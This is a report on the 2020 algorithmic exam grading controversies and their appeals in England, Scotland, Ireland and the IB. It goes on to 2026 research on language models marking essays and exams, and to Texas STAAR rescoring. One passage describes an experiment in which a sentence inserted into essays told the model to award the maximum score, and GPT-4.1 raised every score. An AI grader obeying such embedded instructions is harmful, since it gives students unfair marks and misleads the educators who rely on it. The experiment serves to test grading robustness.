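Lack of knowledge may partly explain why nobody stopped the model in the spring. Until schools submitted their estimates and rankings in June, nobody could run it on the real students, so nobody could say which students would get strange grades, or how many.

But Ofqual had known since March what kind of student was at risk, and by results day it had the numbers too. It reported that day that 96.4 per cent of final grades were within one grade of the school's estimate. The other 3.6 per cent were at least two grades away. England awarded around 719,000 A levels that year, so if the same share applied to them, roughly 26,000 grades differed by that much. Many of those changes may have been right, since some schools had sent in far too optimistic estimates, but Ofqual could not have known which ones without looking at them.

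The other explanation, which fits the evidence better, is that the people in charge judged the model by national totals. The government explicitly made national results a requirement, and Ofqual called them a critical factor. But this explanation is a little unfair to Ofqual, which also chose the model that best predicted past students' grades in its tests and checked whether groups such as poorer students or ethnic minorities would lose out. It found no evidence that they would. However, all these measures are averages, which can look fine even when a strong student in a weak school gets a terrible grade.

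The Office for Statistics Regulation came to a similar view. It did not aim to judge the regulators' performance, and it thought they had all acted with integrity in a very difficult task. It agreed that attainment gaps between groups had not widened. But it found that the regulators had been very confident that the models could predict a single grade for each student, and had not fully communicated the uncertainty. There was limited agreement among professional statisticians about the method. When regulators tested public reactions, they asked mainly about the process of calculating grades and much less about its possible effects on individuals. People had reviewed few individual results before release, because the regulators expected appeals to deal with any problems. The Office called the concern about grades far below teachers' predictions "predictable", and said that checking such cases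 should have been part of quality assurance.

Relying on appeals also made it easier to keep using the model, because a model that makes some mistakes can seem acceptable if someone will correct them later. Awarding the schools' estimates, the obvious replacement, would have nearly doubled the share of A* grades and gone against the government's direction, so nobody with the power to stop the model had an alternative they wanted.

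Without scrapping the model, Ofqual could have had the exam boards list the grades that differed most from schools' estimates and ask the schools for evidence, such as mock exams or coursework, before releasing them. This would have been a lot of work in a short summer, and schools would have defended their own estimates. It would also have missed students whose teachers had underestimated them. But someone who knew the student would have looked at the strangest results. When Scotland abandoned its adjusted grades on 11 August, England had only two days until results day, which was too little time for these checks.

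## Did appeals and other remedies work in 2020?

Ofqual relied on appeals to deal with grades that looked wrong. But the appeals it designed could correct little beyond clerical mistakes, so students whose A level grades the model had lowered got their original grades back only when Ofqual abandoned the model, four days after results day.

### What a school could appeal

Only a school could appeal, on behalf of one or more of its students. Ofqual's *Extraordinary regulatory framework* (2020), guidance dated the day after A level results, listed three grounds: the exam board had not followed its procedures, had used the wrong data, or had made an administrative error when issuing the result. "Wrong data" included the school's own mistakes, but the school had to prove a slip, such as swapping two digits or confusing students with similar names, and could not reconsider its judgement.

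In a guide for students, Ofqual (2020) explained that they could complain about bias or discrimination, but could not appeal on the grounds that they disagreed with their school's estimated grade or ranking. Ofqual attributed this rule to the direction it had received in March from the education secretary, Gavin Williamson.

The model could not be challenged either, with one narrow exception. Whittaker (2020), in *Ofqual confirms final appeals process for GCSEs and A-levels*, reported that schools could appeal if past data was not a "reliable basis" for predicting the 2020 results. A school had to show that its 2020 students differed substantially from those in earlier years. A boys' school that had started to admit girls might qualify, as might a school where an extraordinary event had disrupted an earlier year's teaching, or one whose results had improved after a change of leadership. An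 unusual spread of estimated grades could also count. But Ofqual ruled out mock exams, standardised tests, inspection reports and changes of staff as evidence, and the argument that rising results would have continued to rise.

Even if a school proved its case, the original grades stood unless the exam board found another way of calculating them that it thought more likely to be accurate. Schools also could not appeal over existing errors in the records of past results, or over the board's failure to match students with their earlier results. The exception applied to whole year groups, so it did not help one outstanding student in an otherwise ordinary class.

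Ofqual did not explain in the guidance why it protected the model this way. Part of the reason was probably that a reviewer would have needed another measure of what a student deserved. There was no exam script, and the obvious substitute was the school's estimate, which the model was meant to correct.

### Mock exams, autumn exams and the reversal

On 11 August, two days before results day, Williamson asked Ofqual to consider how appeals could take account of mock exams, the practice papers that schools set. Ofqual's guidance of 14 August still ruled out using them. The next day Ofqual published criteria for accepting them. Schools Week's *Ofqual removes mock exam appeals policy just hours after publication* (2020) reproduces Ofqual's accompanying warning that schools approached mocks in very different ways.

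According to the BBC, the criteria required students to have sat the mock before schools closed on 20 March, under supervision, within a time limit and without having seen the paper beforehand. The school also had to have used the exam board's mark scheme and grading standard. A student's chances therefore depended partly on how their school had happened to run its mocks months earlier.

A student who won an appeal would get the school's estimate instead of the mock grade if the mock grade was higher, according to Dickens in *Ofqual publishes criteria for 'valid' mock exam appeals*. FE Week's *Ofqual removes mock exam appeals policy just hours after publication* reported that some headteachers thought this contradicted what Williamson had promised. Ofqual took the policy down at 10.50 that evening. Its *Statement on our earlier announcement, 15 August 2020* (2020) is two sentences long and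 gives no reason beyond a review by the board. The BBC's political correspondent said the education department appeared not to have known.

Students could also sit exams in the autumn. This was the only remedy in England that could provide new evidence of what a student could do, but the results would come after universities had started teaching, and students would have to prepare after months away from school.

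Some students were meanwhile preparing to challenge Ofqual in court, backed by Foxglove, which campaigns on the use of technology, and the Good Law Project, which brings public interest cases. On 17 August Ofqual told exam boards to award the higher of the school's estimate and the calculated grade. This prevented the litigation, as the Nanovic Institute's *Ireland's Calculated Grades* notes, so no English court ruled on whether the model was lawful.

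### Why case-by-case review was not enough

*Grading gaps in summer 2020*, a study for Ofqual by Noden, Rutherford and colleagues, compared schools' estimated grades with the calculated grades for 246,110 A level students aged 18. The calculated grade was lower than the school's estimate for 39 per cent of entries. The study gives the number of entries as 457,420, but the rows of its table add up to about 657,400, which fits better with most students taking three subjects. If the larger total is right, the model lowered about 256,000 grades.

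In summer 2019, schools made 480 appeals over AS and A level grades and exam boards upheld 250 of them, according to Ofqual's *Appeals for GCSE, AS and A level* (2020). The model lowered more than 500 grades in 2020 for every appeal made in 2019, a normal year. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because one appeal can cover several students and, when exams are held, most complaints go to reviews of marking instead. But even in 2025 the boards received only about 101,000 requests for reviews at A level, and those reviewers had marked scripts to check.

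Even if schools had appealed against only one in ten of the lowered grades, the boards would have had to examine more than fifty times as many grades as there were appeals in 2019.

Extra staff would not have solved the problem, because reviewers could check only the data and the calculation. In many of the strangest cases, both were probably correct: the school's past results were weak, so the model gave nobody in the class a top grade. A reviewer would have had to confirm the grade, however good the student was.

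Scotland had planned a more substantial review. Under SQA's *Post-Certification Review (Appeals) Process* (July 2020), schools could send in a student's work if the grade was below their estimate, and subject experts would confirm, raise or lower the grade. SQA assumed that schools would appeal against half of the eligible grades, and thought it might need 700 reviewers. It had lowered 124,564 results, according to LBC's *Scottish government reverses controversial downgrading of exam results* (2020), so appeals against half would have meant about 62,000 cases, or nearly 90 for each reviewer. Students waiting for a university place would have had an answer by 4 September, but others might have waited until the end of October.

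This plan would have let people judge students on their own work, but Scotland's education secretary withdrew every lowered grade on 11 August, a week after results day, before it could be completed. In *Deputy First Minister*, his statement to the Scottish Parliament, Swinney (2020) accepted that relying on teachers' estimates might devalue the qualifications. He thought it would be worse if young people, especially from working-class backgrounds, concluded that the system was against them however hard they worked. The Higher pass rate rose 14.4 percentage points from its 2019 level, compared with the 4.2 points it would have risen with SQA's adjustments.

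### What appeals did correct

Once England and Scotland had returned to teachers' estimates, their appeals dealt mainly with paperwork. Ireland kept its adjusted grades, but its appeals were also limited to checking data.

| | What people could challenge | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Errors in data, procedure or issuing results | 3,570 appeals by schools | 4,650 grades changed |
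| Scotland | Administrative errors, discrimination found by the school | 664 requests by schools | 442 grades raised |
| Ireland | Errors in transferring and processing data | 33,301 grades, 12,216 students | 18 grades raised |

In England, exam boards upheld about four in five appeals. In more than nine out of ten cases, the school was reporting that it had sent in the wrong data and usually knew the answer before it appealed, so the high success rate doesn't show that the system was good at finding unfair grades. Only about 110 appeals relied on the exception for unrepresentative past results. Appeals changed 0.08 per cent of all GCSE, AS and A level grades. These are Ofqual's provisional figures from November 2020.

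In Scotland, nobody at SQA looked at students' work, according to SQA's *2020 National Qualifications Appeal Outcomes* (2020). Of the 664 requests in SQA's *Appeals Report 2020 Summary* (2020), 97 concerned discrimination. SQA accepted 55 of these and raised the grade in all 55. However, only the school could make such a request, and only after its own investigation had found that it had discriminated against the student.

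The reversals also made it matter much more that students could not challenge their teachers' judgement. In England, a student's grade after 17 August was usually the school's estimate. A student whose teacher had been too cautious now had a grade based on that teacher's opinion, and still had no right to contest it.

Ireland's appeals show how much a check of the data can miss. The Department of Education's *Statement regarding 2020 Leaving Certificate (Calculated Grades) appeals process* (2020) reports that 18 grades were raised, seven of them as a result of the department's own quality checks. The department took this low number as a sign that schools had prepared their data professionally, which may be true, but careful preparation doesn't show that the grades were right. Two weeks earlier, the department had raised 6,870 grades because of the errors in its code, which came to light outside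 the appeals process.

Officials handling appeals checked that the model had kept the students in each class in their original order and had given equal marks to students the school had rated equally. The faulty code would have passed both tests, because it misjudged the strength of whole classes, not the order of the students within them. Finding the error required checking how the program measured a class's strength, but the design of the model and the national standardisation were outside the scope of appeals.

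### Regulators and courts

International Baccalaureate (IB) students found it harder to put pressure on anyone. O'Hare and Amparbeng, in *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures*, point out that the IB operates in more than 150 countries and outside any national school system, so no single politician was responsible for its grades. The IB had shown its model to Ofqual before using it, but this evidently did not prevent the problems. In *Algorithm Shouldn't Decide Students' Future* (2020), Human Rights Watch criticised the lack of both an explanation and any meaningful redress.

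Norway's government and its data protection authority both took up the complaints. After receiving letters from graduates and their parents, the Norwegian Ministry of Education and Research (2020) asked the IB in July to explain how its grading differed from a normal year. In August the data protection authority issued a draft decision ordering the IB to redo the grades. It considered the grades unfair because they depended partly on how earlier students at the same school had done, and inaccurate because they didn't measure the student's own ability well enough. It also thought the IB hadn't explained its formula well enough, given how much the grades mattered.

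The IB apparently raised some grades that month partly because of this pressure, but students' results still depended on its model. It also disputed the authority's case. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020), the IB's lawyers denied that it had broken data protection law and argued that the British regulator should handle any complaint, because the relevant work took place in the UK. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, was discussing possible claims with affected families, so it was not neutral. In *A dystopian story about COVID-19, Artificial Intelligence setting grades and the GDPR*, the Norwegian law academic Cyndecka considered the breach clear. At the end of August, seven weeks after the results, students still did not know which country's regulator would decide.

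In Ireland, students went to court over both who could get a grade and how the state calculated it. One student won a High Court case about eligibility for the scheme before the results came out, according to the Nanovic Institute. In March 2021 the court dismissed the lead challenge to the calculation, on which about 60 other cases depended. Freddie Sherry, who brought that challenge, had attended Belvedere College, a private school in Dublin with strong past results. He complained that the minister had removed school history from the model and that this had lowered his score by 55 points. Students in England had made the opposite complaint, that their schools' history lowered their grades.

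The judge, Charles Meenan, considered this a policy decision that the court could not review. RTÉ's *High Court dismisses Leaving Cert calculated grades challenge* (2021) reports his view that the state had to give up some statistical accuracy to keep public acceptance. He also found that using schools' past results would have made very little difference to Sherry's grades. Belvedere's estimates were far above its past results, and many other schools had been generous too. Flood's *Student fails to overturn calculated grades from the 2020 Leaving Certificate* reports that teachers had estimated top marks for 13.2 per cent of exams, compared with 5.8 per cent awarded in 2019.

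Although Sherry lost, the judge ordered the state to pay 65 per cent of his costs, according to The Irish Times' *State must pay 65% of student's costs of failed calculated grades action*. But on Meenan's reasoning, an Irish court is unlikely to overturn a grading model merely because a more accurate one was available.

### What England's reversal cost

*An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021) found that teachers' grades in England were on average about half a grade higher than those in previous years, at both GCSE and A level. The increase tended to be largest in subjects with a lot of coursework, perhaps because students usually do better in coursework than in exams and teachers used those marks as evidence. Earlier Ofqual research, which Stratton and colleagues cite, found that the order of subjects from hardest to easiest had changed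 more than it normally does between years. These changes made it harder for employers to compare a 2020 grade with one from 2019, or even with a 2020 grade in another subject.

Universities had made their offers expecting a fair number of students to miss the required grades. When many more met them than expected, the government lifted its limit on student numbers in England, but courses such as medicine, which need clinical placements, could not expand quickly. Ireland had more time to prepare. According to the Department of Education and Skills, the Irish government approved 1,250 extra places on popular courses six days before students got their results.

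The reversal also disrupted results for students who had not taken A levels. BTECs are vocational qualifications that many students take instead of A levels or alongside them. On 19 August, the day before GCSE results came out, the exam board Pearson held back BTEC results to regrade them in line with the more generous grades elsewhere.

### Was teacher judgement fairer?

Many critics of the model thought teachers' grades were fairer because teachers knew their students. Stratton and colleagues tested part of this claim by checking whether the relationship between grades and students' backgrounds had changed since 2018 and 2019, and found that it mostly had not. At A level, boys' usual small lead over girls shrank. Schools in the most deprived areas gained slightly more than others, possibly because lower grades have more room to rise. Independent schools also gained slightly more, and sixth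 form colleges somewhat less. Apart from earlier attainment, all the characteristics of schools and students together explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in A level grades.

This is good evidence against a large new bias for or against any of these groups. It is weaker evidence that teachers were fair, because the benchmark was the pattern in exam years, which may itself be biased. Earlier research on teachers' judgements, as Stratton and colleagues summarise it, is mixed. The most consistent finding is a small bias against students with special educational needs.

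The algorithm did about as well on a similar test. Noden and colleagues looked at the 10.3 per cent of students, about 25,000, whose calculated grades were at least three grades below their teachers' estimates in total across their subjects. After allowing for school and subject, they found no sign that poorer students or those with special educational needs were more likely to be in this group. Women and Asian students were more likely to be, but only by a little over one percentage point each.

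However, controlling for the school removes the effect of its past results, which was much of what people were angry about. The study did not examine why some schools had larger gaps than others. It also lacked background data for more than 40 per cent of students at independent schools and sixth form colleges.

Neither study can show which grades were more accurate for individual students. Teachers tend to be optimistic. In 2016 research cited by Stratton and colleagues, 75 per cent of university applicants were predicted higher grades than they achieved in their best three A levels. But teachers have good reason to predict high grades for university applications, whereas in 2020 Ofqual asked them for the grade each student would most likely have achieved.

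Teachers' grades avoided the model's worst fault, because a teacher could recognise an exceptional student at a school that had never had one. Their main weakness was that schools had no common standard. Ofqual had advised schools to check their estimates against past results, and schools had submitted them expecting the model to correct any excess. When Ofqual dropped the model, students at schools that had followed this advice strictly were probably worse off than equally good students at more generous schools. But by then the estimates were the only other complete set of grades, so there was a case for using them even if they were no more accurate than the model's.

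## How accurately do machines mark students' work now?

A machine's mark for an answer can be compared with an examiner's, unlike the grades that the 2020 algorithms produced. In tests published in 2026, accuracy depended heavily on the kind of work. Some general-purpose models marked programming exams at least as accurately as human graders, but one of those models marked undergraduate essays badly, particularly the best and worst ones.

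### Training a scoring engine

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly simple scoring engine built from essays that Estonian students wrote in a 2024 trial of the national exams. Two people had scored each essay from 0 to 3 in nine categories. The engine scored only the five categories that concern language and layout, such as punctuation and vocabulary.

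Software first turned each essay into 108 numbers, including the average word length, the share of rare words and the number of missing punctuation marks. For each category, the researchers picked the numbers that might plausibly matter. Where two were near duplicates, they kept the one that tracked the human scores more closely. They then fitted a regression, which in its simplest form is a weighted sum:

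$$\text{score} = w_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots$$

Each $x$ is one of the numbers, and the computer chooses the weights $w$ that bring the predictions as close as possible to the average of the two human scores. To test the engine fairly, the researchers split the essays into ten parts, trained it on nine and used it to predict the scores in the tenth. They repeated this until every part had been used for testing.

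The engine needed only three numbers to score punctuation, and missing punctuation marks mattered most. About 63 per cent of the predictions fell within the range of the two human scores. In the language categories, the engine did about as well as the large language models in the same study, or better, but it could give fractions of a point and they could not, which made its errors look smaller. It is cheap, and anyone can see why it gave a score. But it measures things that tend to accompany good writing, so a student may gain marks for rare words even when using them badly. The researchers did not use it to judge arguments.

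### Marking from a prompt

A large language model receives a prompt, or set of instructions, with each essay. The Estonian prompt explained that a ninth-grade student had written the essay, repeated the task, summarised the source texts and described what earned 3, 2, 1 or 0 points in one category. The model had to explain its reasoning before giving a score. The researchers sent each essay nine times, once per category, so that its spelling score, for instance, could not affect its score for argument.

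The prompt can also include sample answers. Kubesch, Huber and Havas (2026), in *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models*, gave models examples of excellent, average and failed work from Austria's school-leaving exam. In one version, the model graded each sample and then received the human grade for it, before grading the student's essay. The samples do not permanently change the model, so the prompt must include them again for the next student.

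### The OpRaise study

OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a report from a research project led from Cambridge, tested this kind of marking on 761 psychology essays by 125 students at three English universities. The students had submitted the essays for their degrees between 2022 and 2025, so each essay already had an official mark. In March 2026 the researchers had three models mark the essays: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The same team later published a fuller analysis, *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026).

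The researchers tried 27 prompts on a fifth of the essays, chose the best one for each model, and tested the models on the other 608. None of the prompts included sample essays. The table shows the results of averaging the three models' marks, with more weight on the more accurate models. English degrees have five classes: a first (70 or above), an upper second (60 to 69), a lower second (50 to 59), a third (40 to 49) and a fail.

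| University | Essays in test | Same degree class as examiners | Average gap in marks | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 138 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.34 |

Giving every test essay an upper second would have produced the right degree class for 53 per cent of essays at Cambridge and 36 per cent at Manchester Metropolitan, where it would have done slightly better than the models. The models put the essays in roughly the right order, which this rule cannot do, but they were not much better than the rule at picking the degree class.

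Human markers also disagree about essays. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier research on compulsory units in psychology degrees, where the correlation between two markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. The best single model reached 0.67 at Cambridge, well within that range, but only about 0.45 at the other two universities. Each essay had only one official mark, so nobody knows how often a second examiner would have agreed with it, and some of the models' apparent errors may be the first examiner's mistakes.

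It isn't clear why the models did so much worse at Manchester Metropolitan. When the report came out in May, the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* reported that the researchers suspected the cause was the range of grades, which was widest there. Corsi and colleagues later found that the mix of grades explained only about an eighth of the difference in average error between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge. Even for essays that examiners had marked in the 60s, the average error was 5.4 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge. The assignments, the marking habits and the students' writing could all have contributed. A university therefore can't assume a model that works elsewhere will work on its own essays.

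### Marks drawn to the middle

All three models gave weak essays too many marks and strong essays too few. Corsi and colleagues report these average errors across the three universities:

| Examiner's mark | Average error in the machine's mark |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50 to 59 | +2.9 |
| 60 to 64 | −1.7 |
| 65 to 69 | −3.9 |
| 70 or above | −11.9 |

When examiners put two essays 10 marks apart, the models put them only about 2.5 to 3 marks apart on average. The published averages imply roughly this relationship, where $h$ is the examiner's mark:

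$$\text{machine mark} \approx 60.9 + 0.27 \times (h - 63.4)$$

The machine would give about 64 to an essay that an examiner marked 75, a clear first, and about 57 to an essay that an examiner marked 50.

Average agreement can look good even when a machine misgrades the strongest and weakest students, because most students are near the middle. Suppose an examiner gives 80 essays a mark of 63, ten essays 75 and ten essays 51. A machine gives half of the middle group 61 and the other half 65, and it gives the strong essays 66 and the weak ones 60. Its average mark matches the examiner's, its average error is only 3.4 marks, and it awards the correct class to 80 per cent of the essays. But all ten students who deserved a first miss it, even though the machine ranked them highest.

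A second human marker would also show part of this pull towards the middle. An essay that gets 75 may be excellent, or it may be very good and have been marked generously, so a second examiner would probably give it a little less. If two examiners used the same range of marks and their marks correlated at 0.6, essays that one of them marked 75 would get about 70 from the other on average. Comparing the models with a single human mark therefore exaggerates their fault, but doesn't explain most of it, because a second examiner would still use the full range of marks. The spread of the models' marks was only 46 to 83 per cent of the examiners' spread, depending on the model and university.

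Stretching the marks back out would work in the example above, where the machine ranked every group correctly, but real models also misjudge individual essays, and stretching can make those errors larger. If the machine's average mark is 61 and it wrongly gives an excellent essay 58, doubling the distance from the average lowers that mark to 55. Adding 3.9 marks to each of Claude's results cut its average error from 7.4 marks to 6.7, but stretching the marks as well raised the error to 7.6.

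The researchers also tried warning the models in some prompts that language models tend to bunch marks in the middle, and asking them to use the full scale where the evidence justified it. This made no model more accurate and made Claude slightly worse.

Combining models did not solve the problem either. The researchers had chosen models from three companies, partly hoping that their mistakes would differ. But all three erred in the same direction on 63 per cent of the essays, compared with the 19 per cent expected if their errors had been independent. They also agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the examiners. A university that uses one model to check another could therefore take their agreement as a sign of accuracy when both are wrong.

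### School-leaving essays

The Estonian study had a better human benchmark, because two people had marked each essay. It covered 781 ninth-grade essays and 764 from the twelfth grade, the final year of school. The models were older than OpRaise's: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

On the ninth-grade essays, o4-mini gave the same average score as the human markers, and 68 per cent of its totals fell within the human range. GPT-4o had the smallest average error, 2.66 points out of 27. The twelfth-grade essays were harder to mark. GPT-4.1 on average gave them 4.7 points more than people did, and only 36 per cent of its totals fell within the human range. A harsher prompt raised that to 39 per cent. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better, at 55 per cent.

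The human range was also rather wide. Karjus and colleagues calculated the bottom of the range by adding up the lower of the two human scores in each category, and the top by adding up the higher scores. If one marker was stricter about spelling and the other about argument, the range would be wider than the gap between their totals. The researchers' conclusion that machines can perform comparably to human raters fits the ninth-grade results fairly well, but overstates the machines' performance in the twelfth grade.

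The Austrian results were much worse. Kubesch and colleagues tested four models, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 32B, Qwen3 30B and Mixtral 8x7B, on 101 exams with five possible grades. Without sample answers, 21 per cent of final grades matched the human grader's, about what random guessing would achieve. The best version of Llama, with samples and instructions to reason step by step, reached 33 per cent. That version also had the lowest kappa, 0.23, so its mistakes were probably larger. Mixtral gave almost everyone the middle grade.

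These were small models that the researchers could run on their own hardware, and only one person had graded each exam. Some students' work contained scanning errors that the models treated as writing mistakes. The study is a reasonable warning to a school that wants to run a small model itself, but it provides little evidence about the strongest commercial models.

Some models mark too strictly and others too generously. OpRaise's models were stricter than examiners on average, but GPT-4.1 was far too generous in Estonia. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reported on a paper in which AI tools also typically gave higher marks. A correction that works for one model or exam could make another less accurate.

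### Newer models and programming exams

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since OpRaise's test. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, tested some of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, on two computing exams taken by 570 and 1,038 students. Two people had graded each student's work. The models received the questions, a correct solution and a detailed breakdown of the available points.

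On the smaller exam, the two human graders differed by 2.61 points out of 35 on average. Gemini 3 Flash differed from the graders' average by 1.64 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 1.86, GPT-5.5 by 2.43 and Claude Opus 5 by 3.54. This comparison favours the models, because averaging two graders cancels out some of their mistakes. In a fairer test that treated each model as a third grader, both Gemini models were still more accurate than a human grader, GPT-5.5 was about as accurate and Claude Opus 5 was less accurate. On the larger exam, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were closer to the graders' average than the graders were to each other.

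Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the models that missed so many firsts in the OpRaise study. The task probably explains most of the difference, since checking code against a correct solution is easier than judging how original an essay is. Neither computing exam included essays, so these results do not show whether newer models still pull essay marks towards the middle.

### Wording, style and marking history

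Telling a model to be strict, as a teacher might reasonably do, can make its marking much less accurate. Habibullah and colleagues tried a short instruction telling models to give the minimum defensible score and "never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly". On the smaller exam, it pushed 14 of 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to an average error of at least 8 points out of 35. Three of them gave almost every student zero. The sentences about withholding credit caused the extra error, while calling the marker "harsh" made little difference.

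The commercial models were affected less, but GPT-5.5's average error still rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points, from slightly below the gap between human graders to clearly above it. On the larger exam, the same instruction made seven open-weight models more accurate, because they had been too generous before. A little extra training on about 3,900 human-graded examples made five small models roughly as accurate as a human grader, and the strict wording then barely affected them. This training brings back some of the work of building a scoring engine, since someone has to mark the examples.

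A more detailed prompt does not reliably make marking more accurate. In OpRaise's tests, giving Gemini the university's full mark scheme increased its average error by 1.26 marks, but made almost no difference to the other two models. The best prompt also varied between universities, although the samples were too small to be sure why.

Students' writing style can influence the mark too. Corsi and colleagues measured features such as vocabulary, length and sentence complexity. These features and the university together explained 32 to 37 per cent of the variation in each model's marks, but only 11 per cent of the variation in the examiners' marks. More complex sentences went with higher marks from the models, but not from the examiners. These are correlations, so they don't prove that style affected the marks.

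Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether writing style affects the marks that language models give. They wrote answers to 60 questions in maths, programming and essay writing, then made three altered versions of each: one with grammar mistakes, one in informal language and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. They told Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to ignore style and mark only the content. Llama still marked informal essays 1.9 points out of 10 lower, and Qwen marked them 1.2 points lower. Essays with non-native phrasing lost 1.35 points from Llama and 0.9 from Qwen. The effect was small or absent in maths and programming.

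This is good evidence that an instruction to ignore style may not work, at least for these two models, which are older than OpRaise's. But no people marked the altered essays, so it is unclear whether human markers would have been fairer. Changing an essay's style without weakening its argument is also harder than rewriting the explanation of a sum.

When a model grades several pieces of work in the same conversation, earlier marking can affect later marks. In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Grok-4.1-Fast grade 50 reports by graduate students, either in separate conversations or one after another in a single conversation. The grades differed significantly between the two methods. Reversing the order of the reports also changed how they ranked, so a student's rank could depend partly on where a file name placed their report in the order.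 Starting a new conversation for each report avoids this, and OpRaise's researchers did so.

Students could also try to manipulate the mark. Karjus and colleagues added to each of 100 essays a sentence telling the model to award the maximum score. GPT-4.1 raised its score for every essay, by an average of 6.4 points out of 27. The prompt had no protection against this, and the researchers expect a human reader would usually notice such a sentence.

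### The case for machine marking

Some models mark very consistently. When Corsi and colleagues had the models mark 165 essays five times, Claude and Gemini gave the same degree class every time for at least 98 per cent of them, and GPT-5.4 for 87 per cent, which a tired examiner might struggle to match. But in the study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-oss-120b ranked the same reports quite differently from one run to the next. A consistent model can also make the same mistake every time, as the missing firsts show.

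Machine marking is also cheap and usually fast. Marking the 781 ninth-grade essays in Estonia with GPT-4.1 cost about $20, even though the researchers sent each essay to the model nine times. Running a model on one's own hardware can be slower, and in Austria, Llama took 4 to 12 minutes per exam.

The most promising results for school essays come from a different method, comparative judgement, in which the marker reads two pieces of writing and chooses the better one. No More Marking, a company that sells this method to schools, first asked language models for marks and found that they made baffling errors. Its *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports that the models did much better when asked to compare two pieces.

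A statistical model then turns the choices into a scale. The usual version gives each piece of writing a value for its quality and assumes that the chance of piece A beating piece B depends on the difference between their values, $a$ and $b$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-b)}}$$

If two pieces have equal values, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If one is a unit ahead, its chance is 73 per cent. The computer finds the values that best fit all the decisions. Since the language model never gives a number, it cannot give every essay a mark in the low 60s.

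*The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) reports that No More Marking's AI agrees with human judges on 82 to 83 per cent of creative writing comparisons, while two humans agree on about 85 per cent. Christodoulou and Wheadon both work for No More Marking, but these results come from large-scale use. The company says in *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) that it has assessed nearly half a million pieces of writing by students aged 5 to 16. Agreement was lower in a history trial, at 77 per cent, according to Research Schools Network's *Why teachers are embracing No More Marking's AI tool*.

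These percentages are not comparable with OpRaise's. Choosing at random would match a human judge's choice half the time, and many pairs are easy to judge because one piece is much better. An overall agreement rate also doesn't show whether the AI can tell a very good essay from an outstanding one, which OpRaise's models had trouble doing.

Christodoulou reviews the largest disagreements between people and the machine after each assessment, and finds that most happened because a person pressed the wrong button or was misled by bad handwriting. She still wants people involved, because she thinks students should learn to write in ways that other people appreciate. Her company, No More Marking, recommends that humans make 10 per cent of the comparisons. It calculates that people still see every piece twice, because each piece appears in many comparisons, and that this takes each teacher 7 to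 14 minutes per assessment.

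## What happens when people rescore machine-marked answers?

Researchers usually compare machine and human marks on work that already has a final result, but in Texas people rescore answers while students and schools are still waiting for results that matter to them. Since December 2023, an automated engine has scored most essays and short written answers on the state's school tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). School districts, which run groups of local schools, can ask for a person to rescore an answer. In spring 2026, the state received 64,489 such requests for reading tests and raised more than 13,300 scores (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*).

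People had given 42 per cent of the original scores, so these can't be counted as 13,300 machine errors. Districts also chose which answers to send, and a rescore can't lower a score.

### How people and the engine share the work

Texas redesigned the tests in 2023 to include six to seven times as many written questions. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that, to train the scoring engine, the Texas Education Agency gathered 3,000 answers that went through two rounds of human scoring.

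Under the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), a scoring engine first marks every answer written in English. People then rescore at least a quarter of these answers, and their scores replace the engine's. The agency chooses some of the answers at random to check the engine. It also sends people answers with unfamiliar vocabulary and answers for which the engine estimates a low chance of matching a human scorer, often because they fall between two scores. People score all the answers on the Spanish tests.

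People set the final score for 29 per cent of essays in spring 2024, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report by Cambium Assessment, which supplies the scoring engine. More than half of these essays went to people because the engine's score had low confidence. The random check covered only 9 per cent of all essays.

The scorers do not see the engine's score, so it can't sway them. But the software automatically gives a zero to essays that are blank, have eight words or fewer, or consist mostly of text copied from the reading passage. These and a few similar rules decided the scores of about one in ten essays in spring 2024, and of 16 per cent of essays by third graders, who are eight or nine years old. No person scores these essays unless someone asks for a rescore.

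### Who can ask, and what it costs

Parents and school staff can both question a score, but only the district's testing staff can request a rescore. The state charges $50 per test and waives the fee if the score changes. The principal of Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, where most students come from low-income families, thought parents were unlikely to risk the money, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). The district requested thousands of rescores at its own financial risk.

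Most Texas school districts did not request rescores of machine-marked answers in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026) reports that more than 250 of the state's roughly 1,200 districts and charter networks did. The North East district in San Antonio made no requests because it had looked at its students' scores and decided that rescoring would not help them or its schools' ratings.

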